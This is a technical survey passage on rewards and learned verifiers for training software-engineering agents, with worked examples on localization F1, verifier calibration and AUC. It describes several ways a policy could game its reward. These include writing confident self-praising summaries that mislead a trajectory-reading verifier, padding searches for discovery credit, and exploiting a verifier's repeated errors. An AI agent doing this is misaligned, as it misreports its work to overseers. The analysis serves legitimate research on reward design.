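*Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, May 2025) compared textual similarity with a reward model, in this case a verifier trained on about 57,000 patches for 1,889 issues. Each patch was labelled by whether it resolved its issue. To score a new patch, the verifier takes the issue, the file to be changed and the patch as input, but doesn't require the developer's fix.

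The policy was a 32-billion-parameter coding model that learned to improve on earlier attempts. Its prompt could include $K$ previous patches $\bar{y}_i$, and the full reward for a new patch $y$ was

$$r = R(y) + \left[R(y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R(\bar{y}_i)\right] - \lambda F(y)$$

where $R$ is the verifier's score and $F$ is a formatting penalty with weight $\lambda$. The term in square brackets rewards improvement over the earlier patches. This might tempt a policy to write bad first drafts, but the earlier patches came from previous versions of the model, so the current policy couldn't lower the bar for itself. Textual similarity enters through the formatting term. A patch gets credit for resembling the reference only if it parses as valid edits, is valid Python and passes a standard code checker.

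The team then trained models with the verifier alone, string matching alone, and both. It gave every model the correct files and tested it on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The last column is the first number divided by the second.

| Training | Issues resolved | Patches with valid syntax | Resolved, as a share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 137 | 427 | 32% |
| String matching | 141 | 478 | 29% |
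| Verifier | 171 | 404 | 42% |
| Both | 179 | over 470 | 38% |

String matching produced 51 more valid patches but only about four more solutions. In SWE-RL's own experiments, most of the improvement also came from learning the format. The model here already wrote valid edits 85% of the time before reinforcement learning, so it had little left to learn from string matching.

The verifier had the opposite effect. It added 34 solutions, although the number of syntactically invalid patches rose from 73 to 96. Training had evidently reinforced some code that doesn't parse because the verifier sometimes gave it a good score. Perhaps the verifier's training data contained little such code, since it came from patches that agents had checked before submitting. A parser can reject invalid code with very little compute, so it makes sense to run one before any model-based score, as *Nemotron-Cascade*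 does.

The model trained with the combined reward resolved the most issues, about eight more than the model trained with the verifier alone. Repeated runs of each evaluation varied by only two or three issues, so the large gap between the verifier and string matching is reliable for these trained models. Zeng and colleagues did not separate the benefit of resembling the reference from that of the syntax checks, and the checks may account for most of the eight additional issues resolved.

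The string-matching term still lowers the reward for a correct patch that is written differently from the developer's. The verifier does not have this bias, but it receives only the file to be changed, so it may reject a fix that depends on a second file. A policy could also learn to produce wrong patches that the verifier scores too highly. When the team used the same verifier to pick the best of many samples, its choices became unstable with more samples, as one would expect if larger pools contain more of these patches.

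### Rewarding the right place

Textual similarity partly measures whether the policy edited the right lines. Code localisation makes this a separate task, in which an agent searches the repository and lists the places to change instead of writing a patch. Scoring the list requires no tests or judge, because a program can extract the correct places from the reference patch.

Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCOUT*, trained search agents this way with nothing but a Unix terminal. The agents never ran the project's code, so the team didn't have to install its dependencies or build containers. The reward adds up three F1 scores:

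$$r = \text{F1}_{\text{files}} + \text{F1}_{\text{modules}} + \text{F1}_{\text{functions}}$$

F1 combines precision, the share of the submitted places that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct places that the agent submitted. For a submitted set $P$ and a correct set $G$,

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

This is the same $2M/T$ formula that SWE-RL applies to characters, now applied to the names of files, modules (such as classes) and functions.

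Suppose that the duration library keeps its parsing code in a class, `DurationParser`, and that the developer's fix edits two of its functions.

| Level | Developer changed | Agent submitted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | `durations.py` | `durations.py`, `cli.py` | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Modules | `DurationParser` | `DurationParser` | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Functions | `parse`, `validate` | `parse`, `format`, `main` | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

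The agent earns 2.07 out of a possible 3. If it had left out `cli.py` and the function `main`, it would have earned 2.5 without finding anything new.

In early training runs of the 14-billion-parameter agent, rewards eventually fell to nearly zero because the agent often used all its turns without submitting an answer. The team fixed this by adding a reward of 1 for finishing in exactly four turns, the maximum allowed. However, an agent can now earn a quarter of the new maximum reward by submitting any guess on turn four, and an agent that has its answer after two turns earns more by waiting until turn four to submit it.

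*Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a gentler incentive for agents with fewer than two billion parameters. The trainer subtracts 0.5 if an agent doesn't search or fails to submit. In one version, it also cuts the reward by 1% for every turn after the second, up to 8%. This shortened the searches considerably and changed file-level F1 by no more than 0.63 points. Because the deduction is a small percentage of the reward, an agent gains very little by giving a worse answer sooner.

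### Precision or recall

F1 training mainly teaches an agent to name fewer incorrect files. On SWE-bench Verified, the 14-billion-parameter base model found 71% of the correct files (recall), but only 36% of the files it named were correct (precision). After training, Sutawika and colleagues measured 69% recall and 71% precision.

Lasbordes and colleagues tested in October 2026 what happens if the reward favours recall. They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with F1 and with F2, which gives recall more weight:

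$$\text{F2} = \frac{5\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + 4\,|G|}$$

Under F1, an agent that is unsure about a file benefits from adding it only if the chance that it is correct exceeds half the current score, the same threshold that textual similarity sets for an extra line. Under F2, the chance only has to exceed a fifth of the score. At a score of 0.8, this lowers the threshold from 40% to 16%, so F2 encourages longer lists.

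| Reward | SWE-bench Lite: recall | Precision | F1 | Multi-SWE-bench Flash: recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 71.7 | 48.5 | 55.1 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| F1 | 72.7 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 67.1 | 54.0 |
| F2 | 75.8 | 47.0 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 49.9 | 48.3 |

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python issues, the F2 agent's recall was three points higher than the F1 agent's, and its precision was almost 18 points lower. The pattern was the same on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers seven other languages. Which agent is better depends on how the list is used. Sutawika and colleagues argue for precision, citing a report from industry that irrelevant code harms a repair agent more than missing code, which the agent can usually find with a few more searches. Recall matters more in a pipeline that can't search again.

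### Crediting individual searches

A single score at the end of a search can't show which steps helped. An agent may open the right file and then leave it out of its answer, and F1 gives it no more credit than an agent that never found the file. *A2Agent* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards to address both problems. At each turn, the agent earns the fraction of the correct files that it has just found for the first time, plus the same fractions for modules and functions. In the `DurationParser` example, a search that found the file, the class and one of the two functions would earn 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. At the end, the agent receives the sum of the three F1 scores plus a discovery-commit reward. This reward is the number of correct places the agent included in its answer after finding them, divided by the number it found.

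The trainer must then decide how much credit each search deserves. The usual group average compares whole attempts, so a useless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one. Kim and colleagues instead group turns from different attempts at the same issue if the preceding actions were identical. If two attempts have just searched for "duration", and one then opens `durations.py` while the other opens `cli.py`, the trainer compares the rewards that followed each choice. It combines comparisons based on shorter and longer matching histories, and adds the ordinary whole-attempt advantage so that turns without a match also receive some signal.

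The method improved average F1 over the best earlier system by 1.58% on SWE-bench Verified and 8.55% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, the new agent had higher recall for functions than the CodeScout agent of the same size (four billion parameters), 49% against 36%, but lower precision, 36% against 41%. The added rewards would encourage this tradeoff, since they reward finding and submitting correct locations and don't penalize wrong ones. But the agents also had different tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

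Rewarding discoveries also encourages broad searches. If a location counts as found once it appears in a tool's output, an agent can earn the discovery reward by listing as much of the repository as possible. The final F1 score discourages the agent from submitting too much of that list, but doesn't limit how much it prints while searching.

### What a location score leaves out

Location rewards don't depend on wording, but they still treat one developer's choice of location as the only correct one. The duration bug might be fixable in `parse_duration` or in a function that prepares its input, but if the developer chose the first, an agent that proposes the second gets a function-level score of 0. Lasbordes and colleagues acknowledge that the reference patch is only one possible solution and may omit files that a repairer needs to read. Sutawika and colleagues had to discard issues whose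 fix created or deleted a file, since an agent can't be expected to guess a new file's name.

A location score also doesn't measure the quality of the repair. If a trainer scored a patch by the places it edits, a comment added to the right function would get the same reward as the fix. To test how much perfect localization would help, Sutawika and colleagues gave repair agents the exact locations from the reference patch.

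| Locations in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 45.2% |
| Found by CodeScout-14B | 17.2% | 46.0% |
| Taken from the reference patch | 19.6% | 52.0% |

CodeScout's suggestions of where to look raised the stronger agent's resolve rate by less than one percentage point, while perfect suggestions raised it by 6.8 points. Even with perfect suggestions, the agent failed to resolve 48% of the issues.

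## Training a model to predict whether a patch is correct

Unlike most of the rewards in the previous section, a learned verifier usually needs no reference patch to score an attempt. However, it must first be trained on thousands of earlier attempts whose patches have already been run against the tests.

### From labelled attempts to a score

Most verifiers for coding agents follow a design from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from earlier verifiers for mathematical word problems. SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 issues from 11 Python repositories, with working environments and tests. The procedure has four steps.

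1. Several agents attempt the issues. Pan and colleagues used attempts by GPT-4o, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by their own 32-billion-parameter policy, whose patches the verifier would later have to rank.
2. The tests run once on each final patch, and the result becomes the label. The team kept 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed attempts, none longer than 32,000 tokens.
3. A language model (here Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) reads an attempt and learns to produce a single word, YES for a success or NO for a failure.
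4. To score a new attempt, a program reads off the probabilities that the model gives to YES and NO as its next token.

The program receives these probabilities as logarithms, $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\exp(l_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(l_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(l_{\text{no}})}$$

Suppose the verifier reads an attempt at the duration bug and returns $l_{\text{yes}} = -0.51$ and $l_{\text{no}} = -1.61$. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" are then 0.60 and 0.20, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, whereas *Nemotron-Cascade* would use the raw 0.60 as the reward. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the other tokens, so an attempt with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 also scores 0.75.

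A score of 0.75 from a well-trained verifier means a 75% chance of passing if half of all new attempts succeed, as in the training data. But Pan and colleagues' policy solved only about one issue in five, so the odds of success before seeing any evidence were about one to four. A score of 0.75 means the evidence favours success by three to one, which brings the odds to roughly three to four, or a 43% chance. Ranking attempts doesn't require this correction, because it leaves their order unchanged.

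With one attempt per issue, the policy resolved 20.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. When the verifier chose among 16 attempts, the rate rose to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the issues, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

### What the verifier reads

Pan and colleagues gave their verifier the whole trajectory. A verifier could use less compute by reading only the issue and the patch, since nothing else in the trajectory affects whether the tests pass. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared the options by training a separate 14-billion-parameter verifier on each kind of input. They measured each verifier's accuracy in classifying attempts, and the resolve rate when it picked one of 26 attempts per issue.

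| Input | Accuracy | Best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The agent resolved 34.4% of the issues without selection, so the patch-only verifier added about three percentage points and the full version added more than eight.

This is probably because the agent runs code while it works. If the trajectory contains a command that prints `parse_duration("1.5h")` and the output 5400, the verifier hardly needs to reason about the number pattern. The verifier has much less evidence to use when the agent can't run code.

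The trajectory also contains the agent's opinion of its own work. Jain and colleagues examined a wrong patch for the SymPy library that the verifier had accepted, and computed which passages received the most attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input). The top two were comments in which the agent declared that the fix worked and listed its achievements, including handling edge cases.

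Jain and colleagues conclude that verifiers rely heavily on such statements and can be misled by them. A single example of attention weights is weak evidence, since a passage can receive attention without determining the verifier's verdict. The table is stronger evidence, but its results are mixed. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by three points, most of what the trajectory had added, but lowered selection performance by only 1.4 points. The commands and their outputs seem to matter more than the thoughts for picking the best patch.

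The thoughts did improve the results on average, because the policy was fixed and its confidence was somewhat correlated with its success. Reinforcement learning could break that correlation. If a confident closing summary raises the score, the policy can learn to write one after every attempt without improving the code.

A verifier that reads trajectories also becomes specialized to the agent that produced its training data. Xu and colleagues tested several verifiers on attempts by the agent from Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025). The verifier built for that agent did about as well as R4P, which reads only patches, while verifiers trained on other agents' trajectories did worse.

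A patch or a trajectory may omit the code that determines whether a fix works. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) trains a nine-billion-parameter verifier to look for that code. The verifier writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it could break. Copies of the model then search the repository with read-only commands to answer them, and the verifier uses the answers to judge the patch. In the paper's tests, it separated correct from incorrect patches better than R2E-Gym's verifier (an AUC of 81.0 against 64.3). But it also reads the reference patch, which R2E-Gym's verifier doesn't, so the comparison doesn't show how much searching the repository helped.

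### How much data and how much context

SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on 2,636 attempts. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) collected over 400,000 attempts, of which about 100,000 were usable, and trained verifiers on samples of different sizes. Each verifier then chose among up to 32 attempts per issue.

With fewer than 5,000 training examples, the resolve rate could fall as the number of attempts grew, but with more than 20,000 it generally rose. The improvement flattened out after about 25,000 examples, although more data continued to make the scores more reliable, which matters for reinforcement learning.

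The verifier in *Satori-SWE* also became unstable with more samples. This can happen because more samples include more wrong patches that might get the highest score. Suppose a verifier scores 2% of wrong patches above every correct one. The chance that an issue has at least one such patch is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 6%, with three wrong patches, and about 38% with 24. More samples are also more likely to include a correct patch, so the result depends on which effect grows faster. Shum and colleagues suggest that poorly trained verifiers do worse on larger pools because these contain more attempts unlike anything in the training data.

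The source of the attempts has a less consistent effect. Pan and colleagues found that a verifier trained only on attempts by Claude and GPT-4o levelled off at a resolve rate of around 22%, while a mixture that included the policy's own attempts reached about 27% with eight attempts per issue. In SWE-RM's experiments, the mixture was best for one agent and worst for another, and the differences were at most 1.4 points. Varying the ratio of successful to failed attempts between 2:1 and 1:8 also had no consistent effect on selection. When time is limited, collecting more attempts is probably a better first step than adjusting the mix.

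A verifier can't score an attempt whose trajectory is too long for its context window (the amount of text it can read at once). Shum and colleagues measured this on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolves 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified without selection.

| Context window (tokens) | Attempts the verifier could score | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
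| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

With a 16,000-token window, the verifier could score almost none of the attempts, and the result was about the same as with no selection. Most of the rise from 66.8% to 74.4% therefore comes from the verifier scoring more attempts, rather than from judging them better. This explains the final step less well, because doubling the window to 256,000 tokens let the verifier score only another 0.5% of the attempts, yet the resolve rate rose by 1.4 points, or seven issues. Some of that gain may be chance.

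A context window of 32,000 tokens was sufficient for a verifier in 2024, when SWE-Gym's successful trajectories averaged about 19,000 tokens. A current agent's trajectories may not fit in an older verifier's window, so their length is the first thing to check before reusing the verifier.

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LatentSift* that reading and scoring 16 attempts by the DeepSWE agent takes about 850,000 tokens per issue, as many as generating them. Their method first filters the attempts using the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it already computes while working. A program compares these with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training attempts, combines the result with the output of a small trained scorer, and discards the less promising half of the new attempts. The remaining attempts then go through tests and an ordinary verifier. On DeepSWE's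 attempts, this reduced the tokens spent on verification and test writing by 62%, while the resolve rate rose slightly from 59.3% to 60.1%.

### Judging four patches together

R4P, the verifier from Xu and colleagues, does not use trajectories. It reads an issue and four patches for it, writes out its reasoning, and lists the patches it predicts are correct. It can use differences between the patches as clues. For example, if three patches read a dictionary entry directly and the fourth supplies a default value, the difference points to the case where the entry is missing.

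The team sampled the training patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and arranged them into 7,599 groups with a balanced number of correct patches. They then trained R4P by reinforcement learning with GRPO, so in this stage the verifier was itself the policy. Its reward was the share of the four patches that it classified correctly:

$$r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict}_i = \text{label}_i]$$

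An answer without a properly formatted list earned 0.

One of the team's examples is a bug in Django, a web framework. Django passes requests through a chain of components called middleware, and a component can withdraw while Django is setting up the chain. Django adapted the request handler for each component before checking whether the component had withdrawn, so after a withdrawal the next component received the wrong kind of handler. Patches 2 and 3 correctly keep the adapted handler in a temporary variable until the component has accepted it. Patch 4 is wrong because it creates the component before adapting the handler, so the component gets an unadapted one. R4P accepted patches 2, 3 and 4, and its output incorrectly described patch 4 as adapting the handler in time. Three of its four verdicts were right, so this answer would have earned a reward of 0.75 in training.

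Grouping makes this reward less noisy. A verifier that guesses on a single patch earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over four guesses keeps the mean at 0.5 but lowers the standard deviation to 0.25 and the chance of a perfect score to 1 in 16. Lucky guesses therefore receive less reinforcement. When the team trained a version that judged one patch at a time, training was unstable and the results were hardly better than those of ordinary supervised training.

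Xu and colleagues tested R4P on 1,340 patches from four older agents, about half of them correct. The base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, classified 55.9% correctly when it judged patches individually and 61.9% when it judged them in groups. Training raised the group figure to 72.2%, and R4P got all four verdicts right in 41.8% of the groups. GPT-5 reached 76.2% with the same group prompt without being trained for the task, so R4P's advantage is its smaller size rather than its accuracy.

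R4P's verdicts were also very consistent. For 88.8% of patches, all 32 sampled verdicts agreed. This consistency makes training steadier, but it also means that R4P repeats its mistakes. If both figures describe the same patches, and 88.8% of verdicts are unanimous but only 72.2% are correct, then at least 16.6% of patches get the same wrong verdict every time. Majority voting can't correct those errors, and a policy could learn to exploit them.

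R4P was more accurate on patches with more changed lines, and the team recommends not rewarding extremely short ones. That would exclude fixes like the one for the duration bug, where a single line determines whether the patch is correct.

To test R4P as a reward, the team trained Mini-SE, the agent that cannot run code, on issues from R2E-Gym, with a reward of 1 when R4P accepted its patch and 0 otherwise. Over almost 300 steps, Mini-SE's results on real tests rose together with this reward, which suggests it was not gaming R4P, since gaming would have made the two diverge. The team deliberately left the tests that came with the issues unused. A second run with those tests as the reward would have measured how much R4P's mistakes hurt Mini-SE's performance.

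### Simulating the test run

R4P replaces only the final test run, and Mini-SE could not run code while it worked. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to replace both the final test run and execution during the attempt. Their agent can open, search and edit real files in a simple sandbox, but when it tries to run a program, a language model generates simulated output.

This first model, the transition model, reads the command, the relevant code and the agent's changes so far. It writes the text the command would have printed, including any error messages, and an exit code that signals success or failure. When the agent submits its patch, a second model, the reward model, reads the patch and the source code of the hidden tests. It writes a test report and then a verdict of 1 or 0. Both models also see the developer's reference patch, which stays hidden from the agent.

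Sun and colleagues trained the transition model on 26,000 examples and the reward model on 21,000, all from records of real runs in containers. The records contained results but no explanations, so the team gave each result to a stronger model and asked it for reasoning that would lead to that result. They discarded any reasoning that gave away the answer, then trained both models to write the reasoning before the result.

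Reasoning made a large difference to the reward model, where a mistake about a single test reverses the verdict, but little difference to the transition model, perhaps because an agent can recover from slightly wrong output. With 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When the team tried reinforcement learning with a reward model that didn't reason, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter after about 20 steps, because the reward model was accepting quick, invalid patches.

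| Reward model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | 75.4% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| SWE-World, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted without special training | 76.8% | 76.3% | 83.6% |

Precision here is the share of accepted patches that passed, so more than one in five accepted patches had failed. These accuracies are only slightly above R4P's, although SWE-World's reward model is given both the tests and the developer's fix. The comparison is rough because the patches differ. *SWE-Master* (2026), which used SWE-World to select among its own agent's patches, reports an accuracy of 71.6%.

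Simulated outputs are less useful than real ones when an agent is solving tasks. An agent that resolved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real execution resolved 60.2% when the larger transition model supplied the outputs. For training, though, the simulated attempts were just as good. A model fine-tuned on 5,700 successful attempts from SWE-World resolved 52.2%, and one fine-tuned on the same number from real containers resolved 51.4%.

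The full training without containers raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 6.2% to 55.0%, as measured with real tests. Imitating stronger agents brought the model to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning with the simulated reward added the last three points, or 15 issues.

The reward model then chose among eight attempts per issue and raised the resolve rate to 68.2%, while R2E-Gym's verifier reached 59.4% on the same task. The comparison is unfair to R2E-Gym because, according to Sun and colleagues, the reward model receives the benchmark's hidden tests and the reference patch during selection as well as training. Nobody has these for a bug that is still open, so a developer couldn't expect 68.2% in daily use. Using them in training is legitimate because both are available then.

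### What the labels teach

All these verifiers get their labels from tests, so they learn to predict whether a patch will pass. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) explicitly defines its agent's task as reading a patch and the test code, then predicting the test result without running anything.

A verifier trained on test results inherits the tests' errors and adds its own. Suppose the tests correctly classify 90% of patches and the verifier matches the test result on 75%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the verifier correctly classifies 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of patches, because it is correct when it matches a correct test result or differs from a wrong one.

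The choice of tests also matters. Shum and colleagues describe labelling their attempts with the fail-to-pass tests. Without the pass-to-pass tests, a patch that fixed the reported bug but broke something else could count as a success. They also removed issues that no attempt had solved, since the tests for these are often unfair. This filter removes tests that reject every attempt, but it can leave in tests that accept incorrect patches.

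A verifier can still end up better than its labels if the tests' errors look random to it. Let $q$ be the chance that a patch is truly correct, given what the verifier can read. Let $a$ be the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and $b$ the share of wrong patches that they pass. A verifier that predicts the tests perfectly well gives the score

$$P(\text{pass}) = q(1 - a) + (1 - q)b = b + (1 - a - b)\,q$$

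With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, this is $0.2 + 0.7q$. The scores range only from 0.2 to 0.9, but a patch that is more likely to be correct still gets a higher score. In the example of the narrow test that imports a helper called `to_seconds`, a verifier given only the issue and the patch has no information that the test needs that name, so it can't learn to penalise patches without the helper. It might give a high score to a correct patch that the test rejects. SWE-World's reward model is also given the test and, if it works as intended, will predict the import error and return 0. Making its simulation of the tests more accurate also makes it reproduce their faults more closely.

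The argument fails when the verifier can identify the patches that the tests wrongly accept. Suppose patches that handle only the example in the issue pass the tests 80% of the time, because many test suites check little else. The verifier learns to score such a patch at 0.8, even though it is certainly wrong. An ordinary patch with an 80% chance of being correct gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the verifier ranks it below the wrong patch.

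Shum and colleagues believe that a verifier trained on a large and varied dataset can learn a signal less noisy than its labels. The formula makes this plausible for random label errors, and cleaner labels would help with systematic ones. Because labelling happens only once, a team can use slower and stricter tests than it could run at every training step, or have engineers review a sample. Labels can also come from sources other than tests, such as what users did with the agent's work.

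In the accuracy figures above, every disagreement between a verifier and its tests counts as the verifier's mistake, so the figures can't show whether any verifier judges patches more accurately than its tests do. To find out, someone has to read the patches on which the two disagree and decide which was right.

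## Checking a learned verifier and training an agent against it

Teams usually test a verifier by using it for best-of-k selection and measuring how much the resolve rate rises. While developing SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues found that a verifier can do well on this test and still be useless as a reward. Two of their early verifiers gave almost equal gains, of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. An agent trained against one of them, verifier A, improved smoothly, but training against the other, verifier B, became unstable and eventually collapsed.

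### What selection leaves untested

Selection uses only the highest score, but group-relative training turns every score into an advantage.

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at the duration bug, three of them correct, and two invented verifiers, X and Y, score them.

| Attempt | Correct? | Score from X | Advantage under X | Score from Y | Advantage under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +1.17 | 0.9 | +1.33 |
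| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.84 | 0.4 | −0.57 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.6 | +0.17 | 0.3 | −0.95 |
| 4 | No | 0.7 | +0.50 | 0.8 | +0.95 |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | −1.17 | 0.7 | +0.57 |
| 6 | No | 0.1 | −1.51 | 0.2 | −1.33 |

Both verifiers would select attempt 1, which resolves the issue. But when used as a reward, X reinforces all three correct attempts and one wrong one, while Y discourages two of the correct attempts and reinforces two of the wrong ones.

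### AUC and calibration error

Shum and colleagues propose two further measures. One is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Three correct and three incorrect attempts make nine pairs. X orders all of them correctly except one, where it scores attempt 4 above attempt 3, so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Y scores attempt 1 above all three incorrect attempts, but it scores attempts 2 and 3 above only attempt 6. It therefore orders five of the nine pairs correctly, and its AUC is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

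Calibration error measures whether a score can be read as a probability. A program sorts the attempts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $n$ is the total number of attempts, $\text{acc}$ is the share of attempts in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average score. Shum and colleagues used ten bins, but two are enough for six attempts.

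| Verifier and bin | Attempts | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, above 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| X, below 0.5 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Y, above 0.5 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Y, below 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

X has an ECE of 4/6 × 0 + 2/6 × 0.15 = 0.05, and Y has one of about 0.42.

A real estimate needs far more attempts. In their main evaluations, Shum and colleagues used 32 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 16,000 in all. Measured on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the two early verifiers looked like this:

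| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training against it | Steady | Collapsed |

The AUC gap of 0.095 means that B scores a wrong attempt above a correct one in a third of random pairs, while A does so in slightly less than a quarter. B's calibration error is almost three times as large. When the team plotted the scores for eight randomly chosen issues, A mostly gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped.

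The experiment shows convincingly that a verifier can improve selection and still fail as a reward. It doesn't show whether the lower AUC or the higher calibration error caused the collapse, because B was worse on both. Shum and colleagues also trained the two verifiers on different data, although each had 20,000 examples. A's examples came from several models and datasets, with two correct attempts for every incorrect one. B's all came from Claude and a single dataset, with one correct attempt for every four incorrect ones.

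### Does good calibration make training stable?

The paper's appendix argues mathematically that all three measures matter. It uses the simplest form of policy gradient, in which each attempt $\tau$ pushes the policy, in proportion to the attempt's reward, in the direction $g(\tau)$ that makes the attempt more probable. If $r(\tau)$ is the verifier's score and $c(\tau)$ is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 otherwise, training follows $\mathbb{E}[r\,g]$ when it should follow $\mathbb{E}[c\,g]$. The appendix links each measure to one source of the difference.

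When the top-scoring attempt in a group is wrong, selection picks it, and training reinforces it most strongly because it has the largest reward.

The appendix argues that $1 - \text{AUC}$, the share of misordered pairs, is also the share of comparisons that push the policy in the wrong direction. This is a fair rough guide, but AUC counts a misordered pair the same whether the scores are 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.95 and 0.05, and the second mistake does much more harm. Many of the pairs also come from different issues, and group-relative training never compares scores across issues.

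The argument about calibration has a more serious gap. The appendix claims that with a perfectly calibrated verifier, $\mathbb{E}[r\,g]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[c\,g]$, so the verifier introduces no bias. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and a verifier gives every attempt a score of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from it:

$$\mathbb{E}[0.5\,g] = 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[g] = 0$$

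The average of $g$ is zero because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1. The correct update $\mathbb{E}[c\,g]$ is not zero unless the policy has nothing left to learn. Calibration guarantees only that the score is right on average across the attempts that share it, but $g$ can differ between those attempts. The claim would hold if the score were the true chance of success given everything in the attempt, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

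Miscalibration doesn't always make the updates noisier, contrary to another claim in the appendix. For example, halving all of a calibrated verifier's scores makes them badly calibrated, but it halves every update, so the variance falls to a quarter. The useful signal is also halved, so training is no better. The inequality behind the claim leaves out a covariance term, which can be negative.

Halving the scores has no effect on group-relative training that divides by the standard deviation. Halving X's scores in the example above would raise its calibration error from 0.05 to 0.23 but leave every advantage in the table unchanged. Calibration error therefore matters mainly when it distorts the spacing between scores within a group, or when the trainer combines the score with something on a fixed scale, such as a test result.

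A model can also lower its calibration error by learning how often it succeeds, without getting better at telling good steps from bad ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter agent to state its confidence while it worked through ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, against a success rate of 0.057 per step. The paper attributes much of the improvement in ECE to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. The agent's AUC for early steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, which is better evidence that it learned to tell good steps from bad ones.

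A good AUC and a good ECE don't guarantee a useful reward. For example, a verifier's score could depend only on how hard the issue is. It might give 0.9 to all ten attempts at an easy issue, nine of which pass, and 0.1 to all ten attempts at a hard issue, one of which passes. Its ECE would be 0 and its AUC would be 0.90, better than any verifier that Shum and colleagues tested. But the scores within each group of ten are equal, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

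One of the paper's comparisons suggests that this is a practical problem. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the older SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783. When each verifier selected among 32 attempts, SWE-RM raised the resolve rate from 51.6% to 62.0%, while the SWE-Gym verifier lowered it to 51.2%. Perhaps much of the older verifier's AUC came from separating easy issues from hard ones. Its 32,000-token context window, too short for many of these attempts, may also have contributed to its poor selection.

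The remedy is to compute the AUC separately for each issue that has both correct and incorrect attempts, then average the results. *Aletheia* (2026), a testbed for code verifiers, similarly measures how well a verifier ranks all the candidates for one problem, using Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). It includes this measure as well as accuracy because accuracy alone often fails to predict how useful a verifier will be as a reward.

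### Training data that improves calibration

More data helped most. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on five amounts of data.

| Training examples | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.481 | 0.158 | 0.232 | 0.137 | 0.067 |

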